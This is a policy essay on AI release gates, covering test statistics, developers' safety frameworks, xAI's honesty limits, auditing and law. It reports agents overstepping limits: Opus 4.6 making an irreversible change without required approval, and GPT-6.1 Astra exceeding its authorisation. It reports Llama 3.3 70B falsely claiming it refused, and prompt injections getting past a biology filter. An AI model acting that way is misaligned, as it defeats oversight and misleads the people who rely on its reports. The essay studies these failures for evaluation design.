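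For frontier AI, the same formula has the opposite implication. A developer has usually spent most of the money before it decides whether to submit a model, so only the remaining cost of an attempt can deter it. If an attempt costs 5 million dollars and release is worth 1 billion, the critical error level is 0.5 per cent. With the 1 per cent limit on harmful responses, that requires 528 clean trials instead of 299. If release is worth 10 billion, the critical level is 0.05 per cent, which requires 757 clean trials. Extra trials are thus a fairly cheap way to deter hopeless applications, and a fee or a compulsory delay for each attempt would deter them further.

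Refusals alone are a poor guide to whether a standard is too strict. In one of Hossain and colleagues' examples, many drugs are only slightly better than existing ones. When the regulator relaxes the standard, the makers of these drugs start to apply, and many fail. The regulator then refuses a larger share of the effective drugs submitted, even though it approves more of them in total. A regulator would have to count the companies that never applied to see the improvement.

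The model assumes that the regulator knows each applicant's costs and revenue, and counts every false pass equally, however dangerous the product. *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) shows that when applicants differ in ways the regulator cannot see, a single threshold can fall well short of the best achievable balance of errors. The regulator can reach that balance by offering a menu of contracts designed so that each applicant picks the one with the right threshold for its type.

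When developers plan their own experiments, as in *Certified Safe*, the gate should specify an error level or a minimum number of trials. If it required only that no failures occur, a developer could run just ten trials, and a model with a failure rate at the 1 per cent limit would pass 90 per cent of the time.

### Errors that more trials do not remove

More trials reduce sampling error, but not the error that comes from how the questions are asked. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, gave five models the same 220 questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form. Changing the format moved average scores on the safety benchmarks by about 5 to 20 percentage points. On a bias benchmark, the share of acceptable answers rose from 94.3 per cent in multiple-choice form to 99.2 per cent in open-ended form. On a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, the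 score rose from 33.7 to 53.3 per cent.

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gave unacceptable answers to 10 per cent of the bias questions in multiple-choice form, but to only one in 120 in open-ended form. A gate with a limit of 1 per cent could therefore fail the model in one format and pass it in the other. The format can also change which model looks safer. On sycophancy, GPT-5.2 scored 57 per cent and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 42 per cent in multiple-choice form, but in open-ended form GPT-5.2 scored 60 per cent and Opus 4.6 scored 75 per cent. For comparison, the standard error of a 94 per cent score on 300 independent questions is 1.4 points.

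Gringras scored the multiple-choice answers automatically and used another model to judge the open-ended ones, so part of the gap may come from the scoring. This matters little for a release gate, because its designers have to choose both a format and a scoring method. In the main study, which covered six models and 60,112 scored responses, Gringras also varied the software around the model. Splitting each question among several copies of the model lowered average safety by 7.3 points in one arrangement. On sycophancy, the same arrangement lowered Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points but raised Meta's Llama 4's by 18.8. Gringras concludes that the results do not support using a single combined safety score to decide on release, and that each configuration needs its own test. The benchmarks cover bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and excessive refusal, so the results may not carry over to tests of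 catastrophic misuse.

An average can also hide a serious failure that occurs in only some runs of one task. In *No Task Fails Every Time*, Khurdi (2026) gave nine models 20 office tasks in a simulated company and compared the company's database before and after each run. One task told the agent to stop until an advisory board had approved an irreversible change. Opus 4.6 did damage in 5 of 32 runs of this task and in no runs of the other 19. If every task counts equally, its average damage rate is about 0.8 per cent, which would meet a limit of 1 per cent.

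A single run of the task would miss the problem 84 per cent of the time, and it takes 18 runs to bring the chance of missing it below 5 per cent. Across the 13 combinations of model and task that produced damage during development of the test, a single run missed the problem 80 per cent of the time. The figure was 57.5 per cent in a later check on new models, but that check included only five such combinations, fewer than the minimum Khurdi had set in advance for a reliable estimate. Khurdi also designed the tasks to cause damage in only some runs, so these rates do not measure how common the problem is in ordinary use.

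In 12 of 16 runs on the approval task, Llama 3.3 70B made the forbidden change and then reported that it had refused. Scoring from the transcript alone would have counted those 12 runs as safe refusals. For agents that can alter real systems, evaluators should therefore run each high-risk task many times, set a limit for each task as well as for the average, and check what the agent actually changed.

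A random sample of requests may not resemble the requests that do harm. Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, analyse this problem in scientific design, where researchers use a model to pick the most promising of many candidate materials. If the model badly overrates a share *p* of candidates, an audit of random candidates will find errors at that rate. But the researchers use only the top-rated of *N* candidates, and overrated candidates are more likely to be ranked first, so the chance that their pick is badly overrated can be as high as about *N* times *p*.

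Attackers select in a similar way when they keep rephrasing a request until one version works. If a model gives harmful responses to 1 per cent of requests and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 20 phrasings has an 18 per cent chance of succeeding. Ma and Zhao propose auditing the whole selection process rather than random cases. For a release gate, that means counting a complete attack, with as many tries as a real attacker would make, as one trial. To show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 per cent of attacks succeed, the evaluator would need to run about 300 attacks without a success, which is 6,000 requests at 20 tries each.

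## How current frontier gates are built

The main release gates for frontier models are policies that developers write for themselves. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the evaluation organisation METR, compares the policies of the twelve companies that had published one by December 2025. Nine of the twelve define capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that would pose a severe risk unless the company took new precautions. In biology, for example, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold if it gives people with basic training meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021 did.

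The table describes the policies of five leading developers. The rows for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta use the wording METR quoted in December 2025, which the companies may have changed since. The Anthropic row follows version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July. The xAI row follows the framework from xAI (2026) that took effect on 30 June.

| Company | What it assesses | Number or judgement | Who tests | What it knows beforehand | What a result triggers |
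|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Risks from its models, set out in risk reports | Judgement | Anthropic, with provision for external review | Its own methods, and who the reviewers are | A report, published with redactions |
| OpenAI | Capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement | Judgement against written descriptions | OpenAI, with some outside tests | Thresholds, threat models and its own tests | At High, safeguards before release; at Critical, safeguards during development too |
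| Google DeepMind | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research and misalignment | Judgement against written descriptions | Mainly the company | Thresholds and its own tests | Safeguards |
| xAI | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control | Judgement; two numerical limits under the previous framework | xAI, with some outside tests | Its own criteria and tests | Release if xAI finds the risk acceptable; otherwise restricted access, extra controls or a new assessment |
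| Meta | Cyberattacks, and chemical and biological weapons | Judgement of whether the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe | Mainly the company | Threat scenarios and its own tests | At the critical level, an end to development if Meta cannot reduce the risk |

In every row, the developer writes the standard, runs most of the tests and judges the results. It can therefore work towards a standard it already knows and repeat its own tests until it is satisfied.

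Anthropic's policy gives one outside body some influence over this process. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects part of the company's board, has been able to request external reviews of risk reports, according to Anthropic's log of changes. It must also approve the reviewers Anthropic selects. The person who led the rewrite of the policy says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some of the old requirements seemed to be distorting the company's safety work. If so, the company's own rules had caused the same problem as a badly chosen test.

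None of the five policies gives a model a set chance of approval or chooses at random which releases to test. All the scores contain measurement noise, which the company can allow for or ignore. Tests include hidden content mainly when outsiders bring their own questions. A company could hide its test questions from the team that trains the model, but the same managers would usually be responsible for both testing and training.

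### Thresholds that call for safeguards

When a model crosses a capability threshold, the company must add safeguards, but it can usually still release the model once it decides they are good enough. OpenAI's policy, as quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, rules out releasing a model at the High level until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. Amazon's policy requires the development team to apply "appropriate safeguards". Nine of the twelve policies also provide for halting a release if a dangerous capability appears before suitable safeguards are in place.

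Developers have less incentive to hide what a model can do if crossing the threshold means adding safeguards rather than being refused release. Suppose release is worth 1 billion dollars and the required safeguards cost 20 million. If crossing the threshold meant refusal, a developer could gain up to 1 billion by testing its model half-heartedly and reporting a low score. The same tactic gains it at most 20 million, plus any sales it would have lost because of the safeguards, if crossing the threshold only means adding them.

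Even 20 million may discourage thorough testing. Seven of the twelve policies therefore commit the developer to bringing out a model's full capabilities during evaluation. The policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta include this commitment, but METR did not find it in xAI's policy.

The decision to release then depends mostly on how well the safeguards work. The policies tend to set this standard with phrases such as "sufficiently minimized", which leave the company to decide how many successful attacks are too many. Microsoft defends its qualitative thresholds as more flexible while understanding of these risks is still developing. Such thresholds let a person discount a score after learning that the model recognised the test, which a numerical rule would not allow.

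If the standard is a judgement, outsiders cannot tell whether a company has applied it equally to two models. The theoretical case for a pass-fail rule assumes that the designer sets a threshold in advance and keeps to it. Here, the company that profits from release makes the judgement after seeing the result.

### xAI's numerical limits

In its comparison, METR names xAI and Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, as two companies whose policies relied heavily on quantitative benchmarks. xAI's framework, as updated on 30 December 2025, set two numerical conditions for release (xAI, 2025). A model's rate of lying had to be below 50% on MASK, a public benchmark of honesty. Its rate of answering restricted questions about biology and chemistry had to be below 5% on an internal set that xAI had developed with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio.

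The framework in effect since 30 June 2026 contains neither limit. xAI still requires evaluations before release, but now describes the final decision as "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". The framework mentions risk tiers and safety margins but gives no figures for them. If xAI finds a risk unacceptable, it may do another round of assessment, and the framework does not limit the number of rounds.

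xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) explains how the company scores MASK, which has 1,000 questions. The tester first puts the model in a situation where lying is to its advantage and records its answer. The tester then asks about the same matter in a separate, neutral setting to find out what the model believes. The model has lied if its beliefs are consistent and its first answer explicitly contradicts them. The dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which this happens.

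The choice of denominator can decide whether a model near the limit passes. Suppose a model has consistent beliefs on 800 of the 1,000 questions and contradicts them on 480. Its dishonesty rate is 48 per cent of all questions, so it passes. It would fail if the rate counted only the 800 questions on which it could be caught lying, because the rate would then be 60 per cent. If the developer trained the model to avoid answering 100 of the questions it used to lie about, the official rate would fall to 38 per cent. Declining to answer is better than lying, but the model would not be telling the truth on any more questions than before.

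A developer can easily find out its score in advance. Inspect Evals' *MASK* provides software for running the test, although users must request access to the questions. The score may also be easy to improve, since *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which introduced the test, found that simple interventions inside a model can make it more honest.

xAI published its first MASK score some weeks after releasing Grok 4. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, noted in July that the model had come out without a system card, and xAI's card is dated 20 August. The later scores come from xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) and xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card*.

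| Model | Date of card | Version tested | Dishonesty rate | Compared with the 50% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | August 2025 | Developer version | 43% | Below |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | August 2025 | Standard | 71.9% | Above |
| Grok 4 Fast | September 2025 | With reasoning | 47% | Below |
| Grok 4 Fast | September 2025 | Without reasoning | 63% | Above |
| Grok 4.1 | November 2025 | With reasoning | 49% | Below |
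| Grok 4.1 | November 2025 | Without reasoning | 46% | Below |
| Grok 4.20 | April 2026 | Single agent, modified test | 27% | Below, if the tests are comparable |
| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | Corrected scoring | 1.9% | Limit no longer in the framework |

xAI released both versions that scored above the limit. The limit is older than the December framework, because the blog post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* quotes it from an earlier version when criticising the release of Grok Code Fast 1.

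### Scores just below the limit

Three of the six scores from 2025 are between 46 and 49 per cent. A developer that invested only enough to pass would produce scores like these. But six scores are far too few to show that xAI was aiming at the limit, especially since four come from two models tested in two versions each.

The two scores above the limit count against that explanation. If xAI was willing to release a model with a dishonesty rate of 72 per cent, it had little reason to push other models just below the 50 per cent limit.

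An experiment with Grok 4 Fast shows how easily xAI could have changed the model's score. xAI added a few lines to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before every conversation, telling it to answer truthfully and not to mislead the user. The model's dishonesty rate fell from 47 to 21 per cent with reasoning and from 63 to 54 per cent without. The model card is inconsistent about whether the released model had such an instruction. One passage implies that it did, but according to the results section, the deployed prompt had no explicit instruction against deception.

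If the results section is right, xAI left out an instruction that would have easily improved the score. Adding it would not have changed the fact that the version with reasoning passed and the one without failed, so the limit gave xAI no reason to include it. The omission therefore doesn't show whether xAI was aiming at the limit or ignoring it.

Such an instruction is a real improvement if it is also in the product that people use. Grok 4's system prompt included one, and xAI found that the model's written reasoning sometimes mentioned acting honestly. But customers who build on a model can often write their own instructions, which may steer the model differently.

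The scores closest to the limit are also within sampling error of it. If MASK's 1,000 questions are independent, a score near 50 per cent has a standard error of about 1.6 points. A model with a true dishonesty rate of exactly 50 per cent would lie on 490 questions or fewer about 27 per cent of the time. A gate would have to require a score of about 47 per cent or lower to give 95 per cent confidence that the true rate was below half. Grok 4 would pass that stricter rule, but Grok 4.1 with reasoning would not.

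xAI's internal records could show whether it aimed at the limit. If its developers kept adjusting a model while the score was above 50 per cent and stopped soon after it dropped below, that would be much stronger evidence than the final scores. An evaluator would need access to the scores of unreleased versions to see such a pattern.

### When the test changes

The two scores from 2026 can't be reliably compared with the earlier ones. For Grok 4.20, xAI used a "modified version" of MASK without explaining the modification. It also released a multi-agent version, in which several copies of the model work together, but gave no score for it because the test's instructions interfere with those of the individual agents.

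For Grok 4.6, xAI corrected the scoring so that false statements made in obvious role-play no longer counted as lies. On the corrected test, the dishonesty rate was 0.67 per cent for Grok 4.5 and 1.90 per cent for Grok 4.6. The correction is reasonable, because an actor who speaks a false line is not lying. It also suggests that some earlier scores may have overstated dishonesty, so the 50 per cent limit may have partly restricted role-play. If a 50 per cent limit applied to the corrected test, both models would pass so easily that xAI would have no incentive to reduce dishonesty further.

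Measures without a limit got worse between Grok 4 and Grok 4.20, while the score on MASK, which has one, improved. On AgentHarm, a test of whether a model will use software tools for crimes such as fraud, the share of harmful tasks the model went along with rose from 14 to 30 per cent. In an automated audit, misuse under system prompts that encouraged it rose from 16 to 32 per cent. xAI attributes the audit result to the model's better instruction-following, and suggests this as a reason for the MASK improvement too. The same change in a model can therefore improve a score that has a limit while worsening one that does not.

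### The limit on restricted questions

The one-in-20 limit is harder to check. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* points out that xAI did not specify whether the limit applied when users tried to bypass the safeguards. Whether it did makes a large difference for Grok 4.1, the only model in the series for which xAI published how often its filter missed restricted biology and chemistry questions.

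xAI reported that the filter missed 3 per cent of restricted biology questions and none of the chemistry questions when users asked directly. When they added a prompt injection, meaning text designed to override the safeguards, it missed 20 and 12 per cent. An attacker who made five independent attempts in biology would get past the filter about two times in three.

The model may refuse a question that the filter has let through, so the answer rate may be lower than these figures. The 3 per cent figure is therefore enough to show that Grok 4.1 met the limit for direct questions, assuming the test questions were representative, but the 20 per cent figure does not prove that it would have failed under attack. To show whether it would have, xAI would have had to publish results for the filter and the model together.

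While testing Grok 4.1, xAI also found a mistake in its earlier results on harmful requests in general. Its previous model cards had described a multilingual test, but the company had run only the English prompts. On those prompts, the rate at which Grok 4 answered harmful requests rounded to 0.00. With all the languages included, Grok 4.1 answered 7 per cent with reasoning and 5 per cent without. The error may not explain the whole difference, since the results are for different models. Nobody outside the company could have found the error from the published scores.

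### What outside testers get

Outside testing could catch such mistakes, but developers largely control it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) finds that most third-party assessments rely on publicly available information and products. When developers allow deeper access, they usually do so through individual contracts whose terms are rarely public. They can also influence when the assessment takes place, what it covers and whether the results are published.

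The UK AI Security Institute has had some of the deepest access. It tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release with the model's cybersecurity filters switched off, as The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The institute's findings came out on 28 September, 25 days after OpenAI began releasing the model, which was too late to be of much use to outsiders judging the release decision at the time.

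Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements to give CAISI's predecessor access to major new models before and after release. The agreements were voluntary and did not give the government power to stop a release.

METR, a private non-profit, has worked under tighter publication restrictions. It disclosed in its 2025 report on GPT-5 that it had signed a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. Readers of such a report cannot know what the company would have refused to approve.

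xAI's outside testers have not always received the model that went on sale. For Grok 4.20, xAI gave them an early version to test for refusals, deception and scheming, while its own published results mostly came from the final one. An early version gives the developer time to fix what the testers find. But a later round of training can also weaken safeguards, and the testers' results would not show it. For Grok 4.6, xAI gave outside evaluators an unrestricted version and reported that they had confirmed its own findings on cybersecurity.

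Outside testers supply most of the hidden test content in current gates, but a developer that hosts the model can record the testers' questions. Short access periods further weaken the protection from hidden tests, because testers with little time will tend to reuse automated tests from earlier models. None of these testers is known to randomly select which models to test.

Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give third-party evaluators closer access. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to accepting embedded evaluators. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

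Embedded evaluators could see much that visiting testers miss, such as how many versions a company tried and how the earlier ones scored. They could also run tests without warning. But after months inside a company, they may reveal which tests they prefer and become reluctant to criticise their colleagues. How well the arrangement works will depend on who pays the evaluators, what they may publish and whether they can delay a release.

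### Levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much confidence an audit deserves. The levels depend mainly on how much the auditor has to take on trust.

At AAL-1, the first level, auditors depend heavily on information from the company and can judge little beyond a particular system. Brundage and colleagues consider this the best of current practice and recommend it as a minimum for frontier AI in general. For the most advanced developers, they recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal. It requires more access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and an assessment of risks across the whole company.

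At AAL-4, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. Neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is yet technically or organisationally feasible. Gate designers today therefore have to assume that a determined developer could mislead its auditors, and should set penalties for deception accordingly.

The proposal addresses several ways developers can prepare for a test. Auditors would choose their own measures rather than check those the company selected, and they would protect their criteria against gaming. A developer could correct factual errors in a report but could not influence its conclusions. Standard contract terms would prevent companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they inspect. The auditors of Gujarat's factories, who were chosen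 and paid by the plants, illustrate the danger of such dependence.

An audit would also expire when its assumptions no longer held. Brundage and colleagues recommend regular in-depth assessments of things that change slowly, such as a company's safety culture, with further reviews after a new release or a serious incident. Automated monitoring would cover things that change quickly, such as how a model behaves for customers. Continuous monitoring leaves no unwatched days for developers to exploit, as polluters did, so it needs no random inspection dates. But it can detect only what it is programmed to measure, so a developer that knows the measures could still prepare for them.

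### Duties in law

The European Union has the strongest legal powers over frontier models, but it does not require approval before release. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so when the company's documents are not enough to establish compliance or when it needs to investigate a systemic risk. It can also order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

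Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of 20 billion euros, the maximum would be 600 million euros. Under the deterrence condition given earlier, a fine of that size could deter even if the chance of inspection were fairly low. But the Commission acts on evidence and warnings rather than at random, so a developer whose model attracts no attention may expect no evaluation.

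A voluntary code of practice gives companies a way to show that they comply with the Act. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that signatories must define measurable risk tiers based on what their models can do, including at least one tier that the current model has not reached. This keeps a threshold ahead of the model as its capabilities improve. But companies define the tiers themselves, so they can set the next one wherever suits them.

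California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and comply with a framework that describes their thresholds for catastrophic risk. The law defines such a risk in part by the same casualty and damage figures as Anthropic's draft bill. This makes a developer's own policy partly binding, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Such a penalty would not deter a developer that could save $30 million by not complying, even if the state was certain to find out.

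The law may also discourage companies from publishing numerical limits, because it is much easier to show that a developer has broken a numerical limit than a promise to make an overall judgement. A developer that promises a dishonesty rate below 50 per cent and reports 63 per cent, for example, has plainly broken its own rule. xAI dropped its numerical limits in the first year the law applied, which suggests that the law may have contributed. But the new framework also adopts the vocabulary of the European code, so xAI may simply have rewritten it to suit European requirements.

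Illinois's SB 315 adds annual outside audits from 2028. The earlier analysis suggests that developers would take the most care just before each audit, because the schedule is fixed. Auditors could reduce this problem by examining records from the whole year and choosing at random which releases and tests to check in detail.

Two California bills concern auditors. Under SB 813, as introduced in 2025, private organisations designated by the state would certify AI models, and developers of certified models would get some protection against lawsuits. This resembles the regulatory market that Bova and colleagues analysed, so it would need a way to penalise certifiers that let unsafe models through. AB 1405, from the same year, would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and would let people report auditors' misconduct. Neither bill specifies a random element.

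On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed a voluntary White House accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. An auditor who reports directly to board members has a better chance of stopping a bad release than one who reports to the managers responsible for the release. But the accord is not legally enforceable, so a board that ignores its auditor risks only the company's reputation.

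## Keeping to the rule when a model fails

Most of the models described so far assume that the designer applies the announced rule whatever the test result. This is difficult with the best pass-fail rule because its threshold lies above break-even, so the designer must sometimes refuse an AI model that would be worth releasing.

### Why designers relent

In the earlier dollar example, release is worth 50 million dollars to the developer, raising safety by *d* points costs *d*²/2 million, and the designer breaks even at 60. Suppose the threshold is 65 and each developer gets one attempt. A developer starting at 57 can spend 32 million to reach 65 and net 18 million. If it spends only 8 million, it submits a model at 61. The investment is over by then, so the designer gains one point by approving the model and nothing by refusing it. If the designer approves, the developer nets 42 million.

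Submitting a model below the threshold can be a developer's better option even if the designer isn't certain to relent. The table shows how likely the designer must be to relent for that to be true.

| Starting level | Profit from reaching 65 | Level if it stops short | Chance of relenting that makes stopping short pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 0 | 61 | above 36% |
| 57 | $18 million | 61 | above 52% |
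| 59 | $32 million | 61 | above 68% |
| 62 | $45.5 million | 62 | above 91% |

Doubt about whether the designer will keep to the rule affects the developers with the least safe models first, because they can save the most by investing less. If every developer is sure that the designer will relent, the threshold of 65 works like a threshold of 60, and the designer loses the whole benefit of setting it higher.

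A regulator that expects to judge many models has a reason to keep to its rule. Approving the model at 61 gains it one point, but if that leads even one later developer to stop at 60 instead of 65, it loses five. A company that decides whether to release its own models would find this harder, because it also collects the 50 million dollars from release.

### Testing with and without commitment

Cetemen and Dilmé study a test that runs over time. Their main example is an employee on probation, but their setup also fits a release gate. At every moment the designer can release the model, refuse it for good or pay to keep testing. The paper assumes that a model is either safe or unsafe and stays that way, so a developer can't make an unsafe model safe but can pay to make it behave like a safe one during the test.

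The designer chooses two rates: *g*, at which a safe model earns a pass, and *h*, at which an unsafe model that isn't faking produces a failure. A pass leads to release and a failure to final refusal. The developer of an unsafe model has no reason to fake as long as

*g*(*H* − *V*) + *h*(*V* − *R*) ≤ *c*.

Here *H* is the value of release to the developer, *R* is the value of refusal, *V* is the developer's expected value if testing continues, and *c* is the running cost of faking. Raising either rate makes faking more attractive, so the designer has to divide a limited amount of testing between looking for passes and looking for failures.

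A designer that cannot commit to a testing rule releases a model at once if it is very probably safe and refuses it at once if it is very probably unsafe. It tests only when it is fairly unsure. It then usually looks for only one kind of evidence, and tests less intensively as time passes without a result. A designer that can commit keeps the intensity constant and continues testing even after it would prefer to stop.

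The parameters behind one of the paper's graphs provide an example of how much commitment can be worth. The designer gains 1 from releasing a safe model and loses 1 from releasing an unsafe one. The developer values release at 1 and refusal at −1. Testing costs 0.25 per period, faking costs 1.6, and both sides discount the future at a rate of 1 per period. If the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, deciding at once is worth nothing on average. Under the paper's formulas, testing is worth about 0.105 without commitment and 0.135 with it.

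In this case, the best rule the designer can commit to is to look only for passes and never refuse the model. After two periods without a pass, the chance that the model is safe has fallen to 4 per cent, and the designer would prefer to refuse it and stop paying for tests. But a developer that knows it won't be refused has less reason to fake, so promising to keep testing lets the designer test more intensively from the start.

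If the model initially has only a 30 per cent chance of being safe, the best rule the designer can commit to tests mainly for failures. With both rates capped at 4, one period without a result makes the designer 94 per cent sure that the model is safe, but the designer must still withhold release until the model passes. A company with a finished product and waiting customers would find that commitment very hard to keep.

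### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from September 2023, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if their development got ahead of its safety procedures (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the policy at first allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened the exception to cover any competitor about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

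Version 3.0 removed the pledge on 24 February 2026. Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite: tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate was hostile to regulation, and one company could hardly meet the highest requirements alone. The company also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider, as reported by Firstpost.

Anthropic changed this rule before any model had triggered a pause, although one threshold was getting close. On 10 February, the company announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating the work of a junior AI researcher, but admitted that this was becoming hard to rule out with confidence. Crossing the threshold would have obliged Anthropic to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risks of misaligned models. Two weeks later, version 3.0 dropped both the threshold and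 the obligation. Anthropic still published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, so it was not simply avoiding the work.

Anthropic made the decision itself. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

Under its current policy, Anthropic promises a delay in two situations, both involving a model that can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. In the first, Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will wait until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, and it will wait until its own precautions are as good as theirs. Neither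 promise applies if even one close rival is careless. Anthropic says it may still pause in other circumstances, but it would make that decision at the time.

How binding the old pledge was depends on what people believed. The person who led the rewrite concedes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people could easily think Anthropic had bound itself, though it could always revise the policy. A commenter on the same post recalls more than a dozen occasions when Anthropic employees described the policy as binding. If the staff who built the safeguards believed this too, the pledge may have affected their work even though the company could withdraw it. Anthropic credits the policy with pushing it to develop better filters against chemical and biological misuse, which it put into use in May 2025. Its next promise will probably have less effect because people will be less likely to believe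 it is binding.

### Fable 5 and the two Astra models

On 12 June 2026, the US government issued an export control directive against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which in effect suspended access to the model worldwide. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, says that the order followed a report from another company, not a systematic evaluation. The company had found a way around the model's safeguards and told officials who had taken no part in the earlier safety tests. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining why or saying what had changed.

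Officials relied on their discretion throughout this case. No published rule specified which weaknesses would lead to a suspension or what Anthropic had to do to end it. Sexton argues that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar capabilities but drew a very different response, and he asks whether a poor relationship between Anthropic and the administration played a part. He doesn't show that it did, but a developer that suspects so has a reason to invest in its relationship with officials as well as in safety.

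Of the four cases, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra comes closest to a developer keeping to its rule. The company's policy requires safeguards for models at the Critical level. Axios reported that on 1 September 2026, OpenAI named Astra its first model at that level in cybersecurity and limited its full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. The classification reduces what OpenAI can sell, which is some evidence that the rule constrained the company. However, OpenAI itself decided both that the model had reached the Critical level and that the restrictions were sufficient, and the UK AI Security Institute's findings came out only after release had begun.

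Later that month, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. None of the risk areas listed earlier for OpenAI's policy clearly covers this, so the company seems to have used its discretion to be stricter than its published thresholds required. That is reassuring about this model, but the teams working on the next one learn little from the decision about how well their model has to behave.

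### Correcting a rule or giving way

A designer that can never change its rule cannot correct its mistakes. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. It extended the interval to six months, saying that the shorter one had led to rushed testing. In the same revision, it stopped automatically requiring stricter safeguards for models that could copy themselves and survive on their own, because it no longer thought that this ability, at the level it had specified, justified those safeguards.

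Keeping a bad threshold can also distort the evidence about a model's risk. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic's old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because that could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. They say a company in that position has three choices: keep the pledge and fall behind, keep it but use the escape clause while playing down the risk, or drop it openly. They prefer the third, though they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause.

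From outside, a justified change to a rule is hard to distinguish from giving way. A company that misses a deadline and then concludes that the deadline was too short may be right, but it would have had a reason to reach that conclusion anyway. The threshold for automated AI research, on which the promises to delay depend, shows how fine the distinctions can be. Version 3.0 referred to AI compressing two years of progress into one. Version 3.1 specified that this meant a doubling in the progress of AI capabilities, not in researchers' productivity. Version 3.4 added that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools merely offset a slowdown from other causes. Each clarification is defensible, but each also resolves a doubtful case by treating the threshold as not crossed.

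The timing of a rule change is a better guide to its motive than the stated reasons. If the rule is revised before anyone has tested the affected model, the change cannot be a response to the model's score. A revision made when a finished model is due for release deserves much more suspicion, even if the new rule is an improvement.

### What competitors change

Competition makes refusing a model worse for the designer. In the dollar example, suppose that refusing a model would send half its users to a rival's model with a safety level of 55. The designer now loses 2.5 points by refusing, which is half of the rival's five-point shortfall. Releasing a model at 58 does two points of net harm, so the designer would rather release it than refuse it. The break-even level has in effect fallen from 60 to 57.5.

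Anthropic makes a similar argument when it warns that developers with the weakest protections would set the pace if careful ones paused. The argument is valid if the rival will release its model and take the users. But two companies can each use it to justify releasing a model at 58, when both could have waited. If a gate covers both companies, neither can use this argument against the other.

Competition also makes it less likely that anyone will discover that a model has crossed a threshold. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, rank tests by the severity of the danger they can detect. Each level of danger has a test sensitivity, which measures how readily the tests reveal a model that has reached it. The chance of missing a crossing altogether is

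exp(−*S*),

where *S* is the total sensitivity between the threshold and the model's true level of danger.

Suppose danger runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is 5 and a model reaches 10. With a sensitivity of 0.5 per level throughout, *S* is 2.5 and the chance of missing the crossing is 8 per cent. If the evaluators run out of money for new tests and sensitivity falls to 0.1 beyond level 6, *S* is 0.9 and the chance rises to 41 per cent. If they had set the threshold at 8, where their tests were already poor, the chance would be 82 per cent.

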